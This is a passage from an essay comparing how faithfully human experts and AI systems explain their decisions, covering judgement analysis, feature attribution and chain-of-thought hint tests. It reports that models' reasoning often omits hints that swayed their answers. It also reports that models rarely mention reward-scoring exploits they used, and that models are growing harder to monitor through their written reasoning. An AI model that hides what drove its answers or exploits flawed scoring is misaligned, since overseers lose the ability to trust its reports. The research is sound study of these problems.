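The four patients with high cholesterol have an average rating of 72.5 and the other four have an average of 27.5. High cholesterol therefore adds 45 points. The same comparison gives 12 points for smoking and 3 for family history. If each factor counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the equation that best fits her ratings is:

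rating = 20 + 45 × cholesterol + 12 × smoking + 3 × family history

The three weights add up to 60, so cholesterol has 75% of the total, smoking 20% and family history 5%. The researcher then asks the doctor to divide 100 points among the factors according to how much they influenced her:

| Factor | Share of influence on her ratings | Share she reports |
|---|---|---|
| High cholesterol | 75% | 40% |
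| Smoking | 20% | 30% |
| Family history | 5% | 30% |

She correctly ranks cholesterol first but greatly overstates the role of family history in her decision. If she tells a patient that she is prescribing the drug "because of your cholesterol and your family history", the part about family history is mostly unfaithful. Family history may still be a good medical reason to prescribe the drug, since the analysis measures only what influenced her.

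Real studies use more factors, so researchers can't show the expert every combination. They estimate the weights by regression, a statistical method that finds the weights whose predictions come closest to the expert's judgements. With the eight patients here, regression gives the same answer as comparing averages.

### Doctors, stockbrokers and magistrates

Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, used this method to model individual general practitioners as they decided whether to prescribe certain drugs and judged patients' risk of heart disease. The doctors could take only a limited amount of information into account and, like the invented doctor, tended to overrate the importance of some of it.

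Harries also recorded which information the doctors chose to look at. The reasons they gave were closer to what they had looked at than to what had influenced their final judgement. A doctor might look up family history for every patient, remember doing so, and sincerely report it as important, although it rarely changed what she prescribed. Harries also found support for the idea that doctors' stated policies came partly from an ideal of how such decisions should be made, and that this ideal had guided what they looked up.

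In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, Harries, Evans and Dennis (2000) showed 32 British family physicians sets of prescribing policies, some describing their own behaviour and others their colleagues', and asked them to pick out their own. The physicians were no better at recognising the policies they had stated themselves than those the researchers had inferred from their decisions.

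This result counts against the idea that doctors know their real policies and merely struggle to put them into numbers. If that were so, they should recognise the statistical version more easily than their own clumsy description. But the comparison doesn't show how well they recognised either version. If they usually picked out both, they knew their own policies well, but if they often missed both, the test may have been hard, since doctors who follow similar guidelines may have policies that are difficult to tell apart.

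Nisbett and Wilson discuss a 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein of studies that mainly covered stockbrokers judging shares and clinical psychologists diagnosing patients from personality-test scores. Every study that compared the weights people said they gave to each piece of information with the weights that fitted their judgements found "serious discrepancies". Nearly all of these studies also found some agreement, which Nisbett and Wilson thought was the more striking result, even though they were looking for failures of self-knowledge.

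The early stockbroker studies were too limited to establish how well stockbrokers in general know what drives their judgements. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, studied only two brokers, who rated the growth potential of shares using 11 factors. Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman, in *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, asked readers to treat their later experiment as an illustration of the method because the sample of people and the choice of cases were limited.

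Nisbett and Wilson attribute the agreement between experts' reported and actual weights to training. Clinical psychologists learn that a high score on the schizophrenia scale suggests severe illness, so they could report giving it a large weight before seeing any patients. To test whether experts have insight beyond what they were taught, Nisbett and Wilson suggest also asking each expert what weights a typical colleague would use. If the colleague's weights match the expert's judgements as closely as the weights she reports for herself, she has shown no special insight into her own thinking.

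How an expert came by an explanation may not matter to someone deciding whether to believe it. A psychologist who recites the rule she was taught has given a faithful explanation if she did follow that rule. The danger is that she would recite the same rule if she had departed from it without noticing.

Magistrates' bail decisions are a useful test because the law specifies which reasons should count. In *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, Dhami (2001) used judgement analysis and models of "simple heuristics", rules that rely on only a few of the available facts, to study English magistrates. If a magistrate decides in that way, a rule with one or two reasons may fit her decisions better than a long list of weighted factors, and a claim to have considered everything would be misleading.

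*An observational study of bail decision-making* examined the first court appearances of 648 defendants in Perth, Western Australia. Legal factors contributed significantly to bail decisions, while factors outside the law didn't. That is reassuring about the reasons courts officially give, but it is only indirect evidence about explanations, because an analysis of a whole court system can miss individual magistrates with opposite biases, and a factor can have a small effect without reaching statistical significance.

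### Evidence that people know their own reasons

Reilly and Doherty (1992) found in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* that people can often pick out their own weights from a set. Recognising the right weights may be easier than producing them, because someone might know that she cares more about one factor than another without being able to say whether the split is 75 to 5 or 40 to 30.

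Larger and more recent experiments also suggest that people know what influences their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked American adults recruited online to make 100 choices each, either between rental homes or between films. The options differed on nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them.

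The correlation between the weights people reported and the weights that fitted their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues had also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

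To test whether people had special knowledge of their own choices, the researchers showed each observer all the choices one participant had made, and paid observers more for describing that person's weights accurately. The observers' correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This is close to the comparison with outsiders that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for, but the result went against their view. The choosers seem to have known something about their decisions that observers couldn't see from the choices alone.

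People were less good at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified their overall method, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Methods included weighing everything and looking only at the most important attribute.

These results contradict the stocking study less directly than they seem to. Morris and colleagues showed people nine relevant attributes and asked about those nine. They didn't ask whether a home's place on the screen had mattered, so any such influence wouldn't have counted against anyone's accuracy. They also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices, which a busy doctor may not do. And the participants were choosing what they liked, whereas an expert is trying to get the right answer.

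### How the method changes the size of the gap

Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes self-insight studies as comparing two reconstructions of how a person makes judgements, one from statistics and one from her own account. If the two disagree, the statistical reconstruction may be the one that is wrong.

This is most likely when factors occur together. Suppose every patient with high cholesterol whom the invented doctor saw was also a smoker, and nobody else smoked. Her ratings for these patients would be 57 points higher (45 for cholesterol plus 12 for smoking), but no analysis of the ratings could show how much each factor contributed, because weights of 57 and 0 would fit them as well as 0 and 57. If she said she went mainly by cholesterol, she would be right, but a researcher might still record her as wrong.

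Researchers can avoid this by inventing cases in which the factors vary independently, as in the table of eight patients. But some of these cases may be unlike anyone the doctor normally treats, and she may judge them in an unusual way. Hammond argued for "representative design", which means studying people with cases that resemble those they meet in ordinary life. That makes the judgements more realistic, but the factors are then correlated again. Such correlations may also partly explain why people's reports were less accurate for films than for homes, since a film with a good plot often has good dialogue too.

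Using too few cases can also create a gap between people's stated reasons and what seems to have influenced them. Farber (2026) had 471 people each make 27 choices between foods that differed on nine attributes. Only 12.9% named as most important the attribute that seemed to have influenced them most, barely more than the 11% expected from random picks. Farber takes this as a sign of limited self-awareness. But 27 choices are few for estimating nine weights, and if the estimate gets the most influential attribute wrong, a person who named the right one is counted as mistaken. Morris and colleagues used nearly four times as many choices.

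The statistical model can also be wrong about how people combine information. A simple regression assumes that each factor adds or subtracts the same amount whatever the others are. Both brokers in Slovic's 1968 study departed substantially from this, because the importance they gave one factor depended on another. A broker who says "fast growth matters only if the company isn't deep in debt" may be describing her thinking better than a list of fixed weights does. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants weighed and added the attributes in the standard way, and they think earlier researchers underestimated self-knowledge by assuming everybody did. But this probably doesn't explain the doctors' errors, because Harries considered whether the linear model had produced the pattern and rejected the idea.

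How much insight an expert appears to have also depends on how agreement is measured. The invented doctor's reported shares (40, 30 and 30) have a correlation of 0.98 with the true ones (75, 20 and 5), even though they are off by an average of 23 percentage points. The correlation is high because she put cholesterol ahead of the two less important factors, and it ignores how far ahead. One researcher could therefore report that she has excellent insight, while another could use the same data to report that she overstates the weight she gives family history sixfold. Morris and colleagues also measured the size of people's errors, so their favourable result doesn't rest on correlations alone.

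### Which expert explanations are most faithful

Experts are probably most accurate about the main factors in a decision when they have been trained to follow explicit rules, such as those for interpreting a personality test. Nisbett and Wilson expect the same of university admissions officers weighing applications and mechanics diagnosing a faulty engine, especially if other people regularly check that they follow the rules. Even then, experts are less reliable about how much each factor mattered. If other professionals resemble the general practitioners, a long list of reasons probably includes several that the expert considered but that made little difference.

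Judgement analysis also describes an expert's general policy, not her reason for a particular decision. The invented doctor's average weights don't fully explain any single rating. For example, family history added 7 points for smokers with normal cholesterol but took away 1 point for non-smokers. An expert could describe her usual practice accurately and still be wrong about why she treated one patient differently. That decision is often the one a patient or a court most wants her to explain.

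Experts' stated reasons deserve more doubt when the influence on their judgement is something that shouldn't have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be particularly likely to miss the effects of context and of the order and position of the things they judge. A nurse's note about heart failure and a colleague's earlier verdict on a fingerprint are influences of this kind. An expert who doesn't suspect them will explain her decision by the patient's symptoms or the ridges on the print, and may describe those accurately while leaving out what decided her judgement.

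Experts can sometimes recognise such influences afterwards. In the Mayfield case, the head of the fingerprint unit and the court's expert both said later that other examiners had influenced them. But by then they knew the match was wrong, so they may have inferred this as an outsider would. It would be more useful to know whether experts name these influences before they are told of a mistake.

There is even less evidence about judgements that depend on looking, such as reading an X-ray or comparing fingerprints. Judgement analysis needs a list of factors to vary, and a radiologist who recognises a disease at a glance may not be able to supply one. The studies of doctors gave them facts already in words and numbers, which makes it easier to say what mattered. A radiologist's account of a shadow may not be as faithful as a general practitioner's account of a cholesterol reading.

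## Whether AI explanations match what produced the output

Researchers can test an AI model's explanations more thoroughly than a radiologist's, because the model keeps no memory of earlier tests. They can change one thing at a time (the input, a component inside the model, or the reasoning a language model has already written), run the model again from the same starting point, and repeat this hundreds of times. If removing whatever a heat map highlights doesn't change the output, the map is probably wrong.

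These tests can only check causes that somebody thought to vary. Customers of a commercial system can usually change only its inputs, so they depend on the developer for tests that vary anything else.

### Heat maps of a network that has learned nothing

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps meant to explain image classifiers depend on what those classifiers have learned. Layer by layer, they replaced each classifier's parameters, the numbers it learned during training, with random numbers, and drew new maps as they went. A faithful map should change drastically as the network loses what it learned. Some methods passed, but the maps from others barely changed and still traced the outline of the object in the picture, which is there whatever the network has learned.

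Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, say this result seems to support critics who call post-hoc explanations mere rationalisations. The result is strong evidence against the methods that failed, but passing shows little, since a map can change when the network changes and still highlight the wrong things.

One of the proofs Oh cites against feature attribution is a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) about methods that give each feature a numerical score, including SHAP, one of the most popular. Part of the problem is that SHAP's scores must add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its output for a baseline, such as a typical case.

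Suppose two lenders use models that consider only income (the figures are invented). The baseline applicant earns $20,000, and Ana earns $30,000.

| Income | Lender A's credit score | Lender B's credit score |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 (baseline) | 40 | 40 |
| $28,000 | 56 | 70 |
| $30,000 (Ana) | 60 | 60 |
| $31,000 | 62 | 55 |

Lender A's and lender B's models both give Ana 20 points more than the baseline. Income is the only possible reason, so both explanations are "income: +20". But a small pay rise would raise her score with lender A and lower it with lender B. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that when models are flexible enough, explanations of this kind can be no better than random guessing for telling whether a small change would raise or lower the output.

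The theorem shows what can happen, but not how often it does. Ana can also easily get around this limit by running the model with an income of $31,000. Oh reports that Bilodeau's team found methods designed for a specific question, such as those that alter the input, to be much more reliable than general-purpose scores.

### Attribution methods since then

Later work has not produced a general-purpose method that users can simply trust. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists ways explanations go wrong, using credit decisions as examples. An explanation might cite stable employment when the model doesn't use it. SHAP might give two different sets of important features for the same applicant and model, because it usually estimates its scores from a random sample. An exact calculation would have to consider every combination of features, and 30 features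 have more than a billion. Larger samples reduce this instability but take longer.

The problem in another of their examples is harder to fix. A bank tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller request. It leaves out that she would also have got it if she were a man. Both statements are true of the model, so rerunning the model to check the bank's explanation would confirm it. Rerunning it with only her sex changed would expose the omission, but somebody has to think of running that test.

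Hatherley and colleagues describe an argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that an explanation which matched a model completely would be the model itself, so anything simpler must be wrong somewhere. This is a good objection to any simple summary of a whole model, but it has less force against a narrow claim. "You would have been approved with $200 more income" can be exactly right about a model far too complicated to describe. A method like LIME fits its explanation to what the model does with similar inputs, so critics go too far when they say that any match between a post-hoc explanation and the model's reasoning is a matter of chance.

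Attribution methods are hard to evaluate overall because, as Oh notes, researchers seldom have a known correct explanation to compare with and disagree about how to judge explanations. They can create a case with a known answer by training a model to rely on a misleading clue, then check whether the explanation reveals it. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Adebayo and others which found that explanations may fail this test. This is a serious weakness, because a hospital would most want an explanation in cases like that of the X-ray classifier that relied on a marker.

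### Planting a hint

Researchers test language models in a similar way, by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied it to models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

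Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 models, all but a few of them newer, using 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to that wrong answer.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

One hint reported the opinion of a Stanford professor. Another told the model that it had chosen the wrong answer itself in an earlier conversation. Others presented the wrong answer as coming from data attached to the question, from an automated grading system or from a stolen answer key. (A sixth kind of hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, changed too few answers to be much use.)

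The five written hints changed 10,276 answers. Young scored them in two ways. In the stricter one, a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. The other accepted any chain that contained certain keywords, such as "professor believes", and sent only the rest to a panel of three models. These are the results for seven of the models and for all 12 together:

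| Model | Hint acknowledged (strict) | Hint acknowledged (keywords first) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |
| All 12 models | 70% | 83% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen's test and 75% in Young's. Young thinks the scores differ because the newer hints were more explicit, the scoring methods were not the same, and the developer may have updated the model. A single percentage is therefore little use for judging a model unless we know how the researchers worded the hint and scored the response. Model size hardly predicted the result.

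The two scoring methods disagreed most about the hint that gave a professor's opinion. The strict judge found that 54% of the affected chains acknowledged the hint, while the keyword method found 97%. A chain that mentions the professor's opinion but justifies the same answer on other grounds would pass the keyword search but might well fail the strict judge. Such a chain resembles a radiologist's report that mentions the request form but presents the diagnosis as based on the film alone.

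Hints about the model's own earlier answer had the lowest strict score, 35.5%, but the low score may be partly an artefact of the test. These hints changed only 650 of about 6,000 answers. An unsure model may switch answers after any change to a question, and will sometimes land on the hinted one by accident. Its reasoning would then have no influence from the hint to acknowledge, but the test would count it as unfaithful. If this happened in 3% of runs (an invented figure), it would account for about 180 of the 650 cases, and the model would have acknowledged the hint in 49% of the others. The same correction would raise the rate for the stolen answer key only from 79% to 84%, because that hint changed many more answers.

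*CRoS* (2026) describes a version of the test that reduces this problem. It uses only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. It also asks for an open-ended answer, which a model is much less likely to match by luck than one of four options.

Most users read only the final answer, which usually doesn't mention the hint. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the information. A final answer may also omit the hint simply because it omits most of the reasoning, and keyword counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

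Nearly all of these hints were wrong. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on 445 logic puzzles acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that is typical, tests that use wrong hints overstate how fully chains of thought report outside influences that happen to be right.

### What it means when the hint is missing

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short text could list everything that affected an answer. They ran the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the affected chains failed it. They then replaced each failed chain with three dots. If the answer changed, the model must have been using the text. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many comparisons,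 and in 60% in one.

That is good evidence that the text often influenced the answer, but not that it would show a reader why the model chose that answer. A hint can bias the reasoning that produces the answer without being mentioned anywhere. Zaman and Srivastava found signs of this. Similarly, the radiologist who saw a hazy patch as abnormal because of the request form did use the reason she gave.

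They also argue that models will often mention the hint if given more attempts. With 16 attempts per case, one model produced at least one chain that mentioned the professor's hint in close to 90% of cases. But a model that mentioned the hint only 13% of the time would also reach that figure over 16 attempts, and a user normally sees only one. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in attached data or a visual pattern, which suggests that the models hardly ever mention those hints.

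In practice, models are often influenced by something they have picked up about the user rather than by a planted answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model received a clue about the user's political or other leanings, either in the user's message or through a software tool that fetches documents. The clue was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails.

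Gema and colleagues then counted how often the reasoning behind answers that agreed with the user's leanings recorded a decision to tailor the answer, a stricter test than whether it mentioned the clue. For all 15 models, such records were more common when the clue was a plain summary than when the model had to infer the user's leanings, and more common when the clue came in the message than through a tool. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. There was a related gap in how often answers agreed with the user without any such record. Instructing the models to explain how each source had shaped the answer narrowed that gap for seven models and widened it for four.

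Some of this may be coincidence. Every question appeared with clues pointing each way, so a model that always took the same side would agree with the user half the time. The rates of agreement were between 43% and 58%. The researchers reduced the problem by leaving out cases where the model took a firm side without any clue. But agreement was lowest when the clue was raw material fetched by a tool. If those clues influenced the model less, there was also less influence to record in its reasoning.

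Training can change how often a model mentions what influenced it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model practised arithmetic with hints that were right 75% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, taught the model to follow the hints, including wrong ones, but its reasoning rarely mentioned them. Chen and colleagues had found something similar when training rewarded models for exploiting flawed scoring. According to Young's summary, the models' reasoning mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time. Rewarding results alone doesn't reward a model for mentioning the shortcut it used. However, four modified training methods in the arithmetic experiment all raised the rate of mentions substantially, so a low rate isn't inevitable.

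### How a model adds, and how it describes adding

Tests with planted hints can show only that an explanation leaves something out. To find out what the model does instead, researchers have to look inside it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel processes, one that estimates the sum and one that works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, for example, and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

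When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The answer was right and the method is valid, but the explanation didn't match the computation the researchers found inside the model. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

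This is very close to Nisbett and Wilson's proposal that people often explain a judgement by giving the reason their culture supplies for judgements like it. The evidence about the model is more direct, because the researchers could trace the calculation. But it covers only one kind of problem in one model, and the researchers report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

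A second experiment used almost the same method as the studies of how people choose homes and films, and its result was more favourable. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Morris and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays. They set the weight of each attribute at random and showed the models only example choices, not the weights. When asked afterwards how much each attribute mattered, the models gave answers that matched the weights reasonably well. Further training on accurate reports improved their answers, even about decisions that the training hadn't covered.

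Nisbett and Wilson raised the concern that people's accurate reports might only repeat common opinion. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from common opinion and must have drawn on something they had learned about their own choices.

The two findings are compatible because Lindsey's team asked about the steps of a calculation, while Plunkett's asked what mattered in a choice. People were also better at reporting which factors mattered to them than at describing how they had combined those factors.

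### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

A chain of thought is most likely to be informative when the model can't solve the problem without writing out intermediate steps, because those steps must then contribute to the answer. If the model doesn't need them, the text may have little to do with the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) mentions a study that examined models' internal activity and found "Reasoning Theater", in which a model reaches its answer early but continues to produce reasoning.

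Newer models seem to need written reasoning less. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without writing it down. Some later stages of training can also increase a model's control over the contents of its chain of thought. OpenAI calls these imperfect measures, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

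The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models before their release, reached a similar conclusion a month later. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

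Both organisations mainly want to catch harmful behaviour, and a chain of thought can reveal a harmful plan without being a complete explanation. But reasoning that a model doesn't write down is also missing from its explanations. Young's 70% figure comes from models available by early 2026, and might be too high for models that can do more of their reasoning without text.

### Do language models have confirmation bias?

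Language models learn from human writing, so they might share experts' confirmation bias. People who argue that experts and AI deserve equal scepticism usually treat this bias as a human fault that corresponds to a different fault in AI.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured how strongly a suggestion affects the answers of three small models. They added a sentence to multiple-choice questions, which said that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a particular answer was right. Two of the models answered each question 500 times in each condition, so the researchers could estimate how the suggestion changed the probability of each answer.

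On average, a hint multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by roughly the same factor whether the model had initially given that answer a low probability or a fairly high one, which is how a logical reasoner treats evidence of a fixed strength. But the models misjudged how strong the evidence was. Hints from the professor had the most influence, and hints from the dog had almost exactly as much as hints from the friend. One model's reasoning included a candid explanation of this bad judgement, "I must trust the Dog's intuition".

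Guo and colleagues also stated how accurate a source was. Suppose a source picks the right answer out of four with probability r, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong ones at random. The likelihood ratio for its suggestion is then:

r ÷ ((1 − r)/3) = 3r/(1 − r)

For a source that is right 70% of the time, the ratio is 7, so its suggestion is useful evidence. At 25%, which is pure guessing, the ratio is 1 and the suggestion should not change the answer's probability. Below 25%, the suggestion counts against the answer, and at zero it rules the answer out. Yet the two models tested substantially raised the probability of the suggested answer even when the source's stated accuracy was 25% or zero. They could respond correctly when told plainly that an answer was wrong, so they seem to have trouble weighing the source.

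This is susceptibility to suggestion, which is closer to contextual bias than to confirmation bias because the models had not already settled on the dog's answer. The models were small enough to run hundreds of times per question, and much larger ones may weigh sources better.

Young's hint about the model's own earlier answer comes closer to testing whether models favour what they already believe. It changed about 11% of answers, compared with 34% for the professor's opinion, so an authority swayed these models far more than their own supposed earlier answer did. But that answer was made up and usually conflicted with what the model would otherwise have said, so a model that resisted it could equally have been sticking to a real belief.

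In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) measured how likely a model was to give each answer without written reasoning, and treated this as its initial belief. This belief was related to both the reasoning the model then wrote and the answer it drew from that reasoning, which they consider strong evidence of confirmation bias.

We would expect a relationship of this kind whether or not the model were biased. A model that has learned a fact will tend to give the right answer immediately and then write reasoning that supports it, just as a physician who suspects pneumonia for good reasons will often find signs of it. A stricter test, modelled on the bead-drawing studies that Nickerson describes, would check whether a model grows more confident after evidence that favours neither answer. The experiments so far make it likely that an early leaning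 or a suggestion can slant a model's reasoning, but they don't show whether this happens more or less in models than in experts.

### Which comparisons with experts are fair

The AI and human studies that are most alike are those of decision weights. Plunkett's team, who studied models, and the researchers who study people both compare reported weights with the weights that explain the choices. The studies still differ, because the models had artificial preferences and the people were choosing homes and films for themselves. General practitioners, who overrated some of the information they had used, may be a better guide to experts.

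Feature attribution is more like judgement analysis than like an expert's stated reasons. LIME fits a simple equation to a model's outputs, just as a psychologist fits one to a doctor's ratings, so in both cases an outsider is reconstructing the judgement. If the equation is wrong, the method has failed, whereas a doctor who misreports how much weight she gives each factor has failed to describe her own judgement. Comparing the errors of an attribution method such as SHAP with the doctor's therefore doesn't show whether the model or the doctor explains itself better.

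No study of experts described so far gives a figure comparable to the 70% from the hint test. The fingerprint experiments counted decisions that changed after a misleading story, but not how often the examiners who changed them gave the story as a reason. None of the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study mentioned position, but few people would think of position as a reason, while a professor's opinion is an obvious one to mention. The difference between 0% and 70% may therefore come from the kind of influence rather than from whether a person or a model was explaining.

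Timing also matters, because a model writes its chain of thought before its answer, while experts usually explain themselves afterwards, to somebody else. An expert's report to a patient is more like a model's final answer, where models mentioned the hint much less often than in the chain of thought. The nearest human equivalent of the chain of thought would be a recording of a radiologist thinking aloud as she reads the film.

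Researchers could compare human and AI explanations directly by giving radiologists and a model the same films, some with a misleading request form and some without. They would identify the diagnoses that the form changed, then have the same judges count how many of those reports mention the form, without knowing who wrote each one. Each radiologist could see a given film only once or twice, so the researchers would need many radiologists to match what they could learn from testing the model for an afternoon.

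## How people read explanations from experts and from AI

A radiologist's report and a model's chain of thought can both leave out what determined the diagnosis. This omission is most harmful when readers feel they understand the decision and stop checking it. Experiments only partly support the assumption, common among people who call for equal scepticism, that the public already doubts AI's reasons more than an expert's.

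### The feeling of understanding a human expert

In *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, the journalist Emma Young (2022) describes experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues. Online participants read about a human expert or an algorithm that had to decide whether a defendant was likely to reoffend, whether an MRI scan showed a disease, or whom to hire after a video interview. They then rated how well they understood how the expert or algorithm would decide. In all three cases, those who read about a human gave higher ratings.

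Other participants had to explain how the expert or algorithm would reach the decision before they gave their ratings, which tends to make people notice what they don't know. Ratings fell for both, but further for the human expert, and in some cases the gap disappeared. Much of the extra understanding people claimed to have of the human expert was therefore an illusion.

Bonezzi and colleagues think people project their own way of thinking onto other people more than onto algorithms. In one test, they told some participants that non-experts find it easy to judge a defendant's risk of reoffending. Those participants then felt they understood the human expert better, but not the algorithm. In another test, participants thought about what made them different from a radiologist or from an algorithm. This lowered their ratings for the radiologist only.

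These participants rated their feeling of understanding without being given an explanation to believe or doubt. The results suggest that people will ask an expert for fewer reasons because they think they can already guess them, but don't show that people find an expert's reasons more convincing. Emma Young also points out that people may trust judges and doctors because of their long and competitive training, whether or not they feel they understand them.

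### Changing only the label

A direct test would give everyone the same explanation, telling half that an expert wrote it and half that an AI did. Reis and colleagues came close in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024). Their 2,280 participants read identical medical advice labelled as coming from a physician, an AI or a physician using AI. Participants who thought AI was involved rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it. Pafla, Larson and Hancock cite a similar result in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) from Mok and colleagues, whose participants preferred predictions labelled as human to identical ones labelled as AI.

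People don't prefer human advice for every task, though. PsyPost's *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* (2023) reports that people who were unsure of an objective answer could be more likely to go along with an AI than with another person, while other people may still have more influence on matters of taste or opinion. Humans also seem to have more influence when the advice is about moral behaviour. Xu, Zhao and Yu's *Employees adhere less to advice on moral behavior from artificial intelligence supervisors* (2025) found in six experiments with 1,642 people that participants followed such advice less when it came from an AI supervisor. This was apparently because they worried less about what an AI would think of them, a reason unrelated to the quality of the advice.

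Pafla and colleagues did the reverse of a label experiment, presenting every explanation as the work of an AI although people had produced some of them. The 136 participants judged whether an AI had answered questions about a short text correctly. Most saw either a written explanation or a copy of the text with the important words highlighted. Participants found highlighting by people more helpful than highlighting by software. But those who trusted the AI or liked its explanations more generally did worse at the task. This was partly built into the design, because the AI was wrong half the time and doubting it helped.

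None of these experiments gave people the same reasons for the same diagnosis under both labels and then counted how many mistakes they caught. Reis's experiment came closest, but its participants were rating advice to imaginary patients. People seem to rate medical advice lower when they learn that AI was involved, but it is less clear that they read AI's reasons more critically.

### Lay readers and fluent explanations

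Lay readers often trust an AI's explanation too much when it is well written. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an AI, which was right about ten and wrong about two. The senior author, Ghassemi, had warned in 2021 about the "false hope" of AI explanations.

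Everyone saw the AI's prediction and how confident it was. Some also saw a heat map, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with people's judgements without AI:

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
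| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation had the best overall result because the AI was usually right. Compared with a bare prediction, it increased the benefit of right advice by 4.8 points and the harm of wrong advice by 6.5 points. If those effects stayed the same with a less accurate AI, the explanation would be better than the bare prediction only if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. The explanations seem to have made people follow the AI more without helping them tell when to follow it. However, the evidence that written explanations did more harm than bare predictions when the AI was wrong is only moderately strong, and the differences in the last column could be due to chance.

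One AI made the diagnosis, and a separate language model was given that diagnosis and wrote reasons for it, so the explanation could not reveal what had led to the diagnosis. In one case, the first AI mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, and the language model wrote that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Harmless moles can be uneven too, but a lay reader may not know that. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that participants found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

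If a program writes reasons for any diagnosis it receives, those reasons are no evidence that the diagnosis is right, just as a heat map is no evidence if software draws one for every image. These readers treated the reasons as evidence. They might have made the same mistake with a physician's explanation, but the experiment didn't include one, so it can't show whether people overrate AI explanations more than human ones.

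### Do explanations help professionals catch errors?

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease in each photograph. On their own, the physicians named the right disease first only 11.5% of the time, and the AI's help raised this by more than 20 percentage points. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist misleading explanations because they check them against their medical knowledge.

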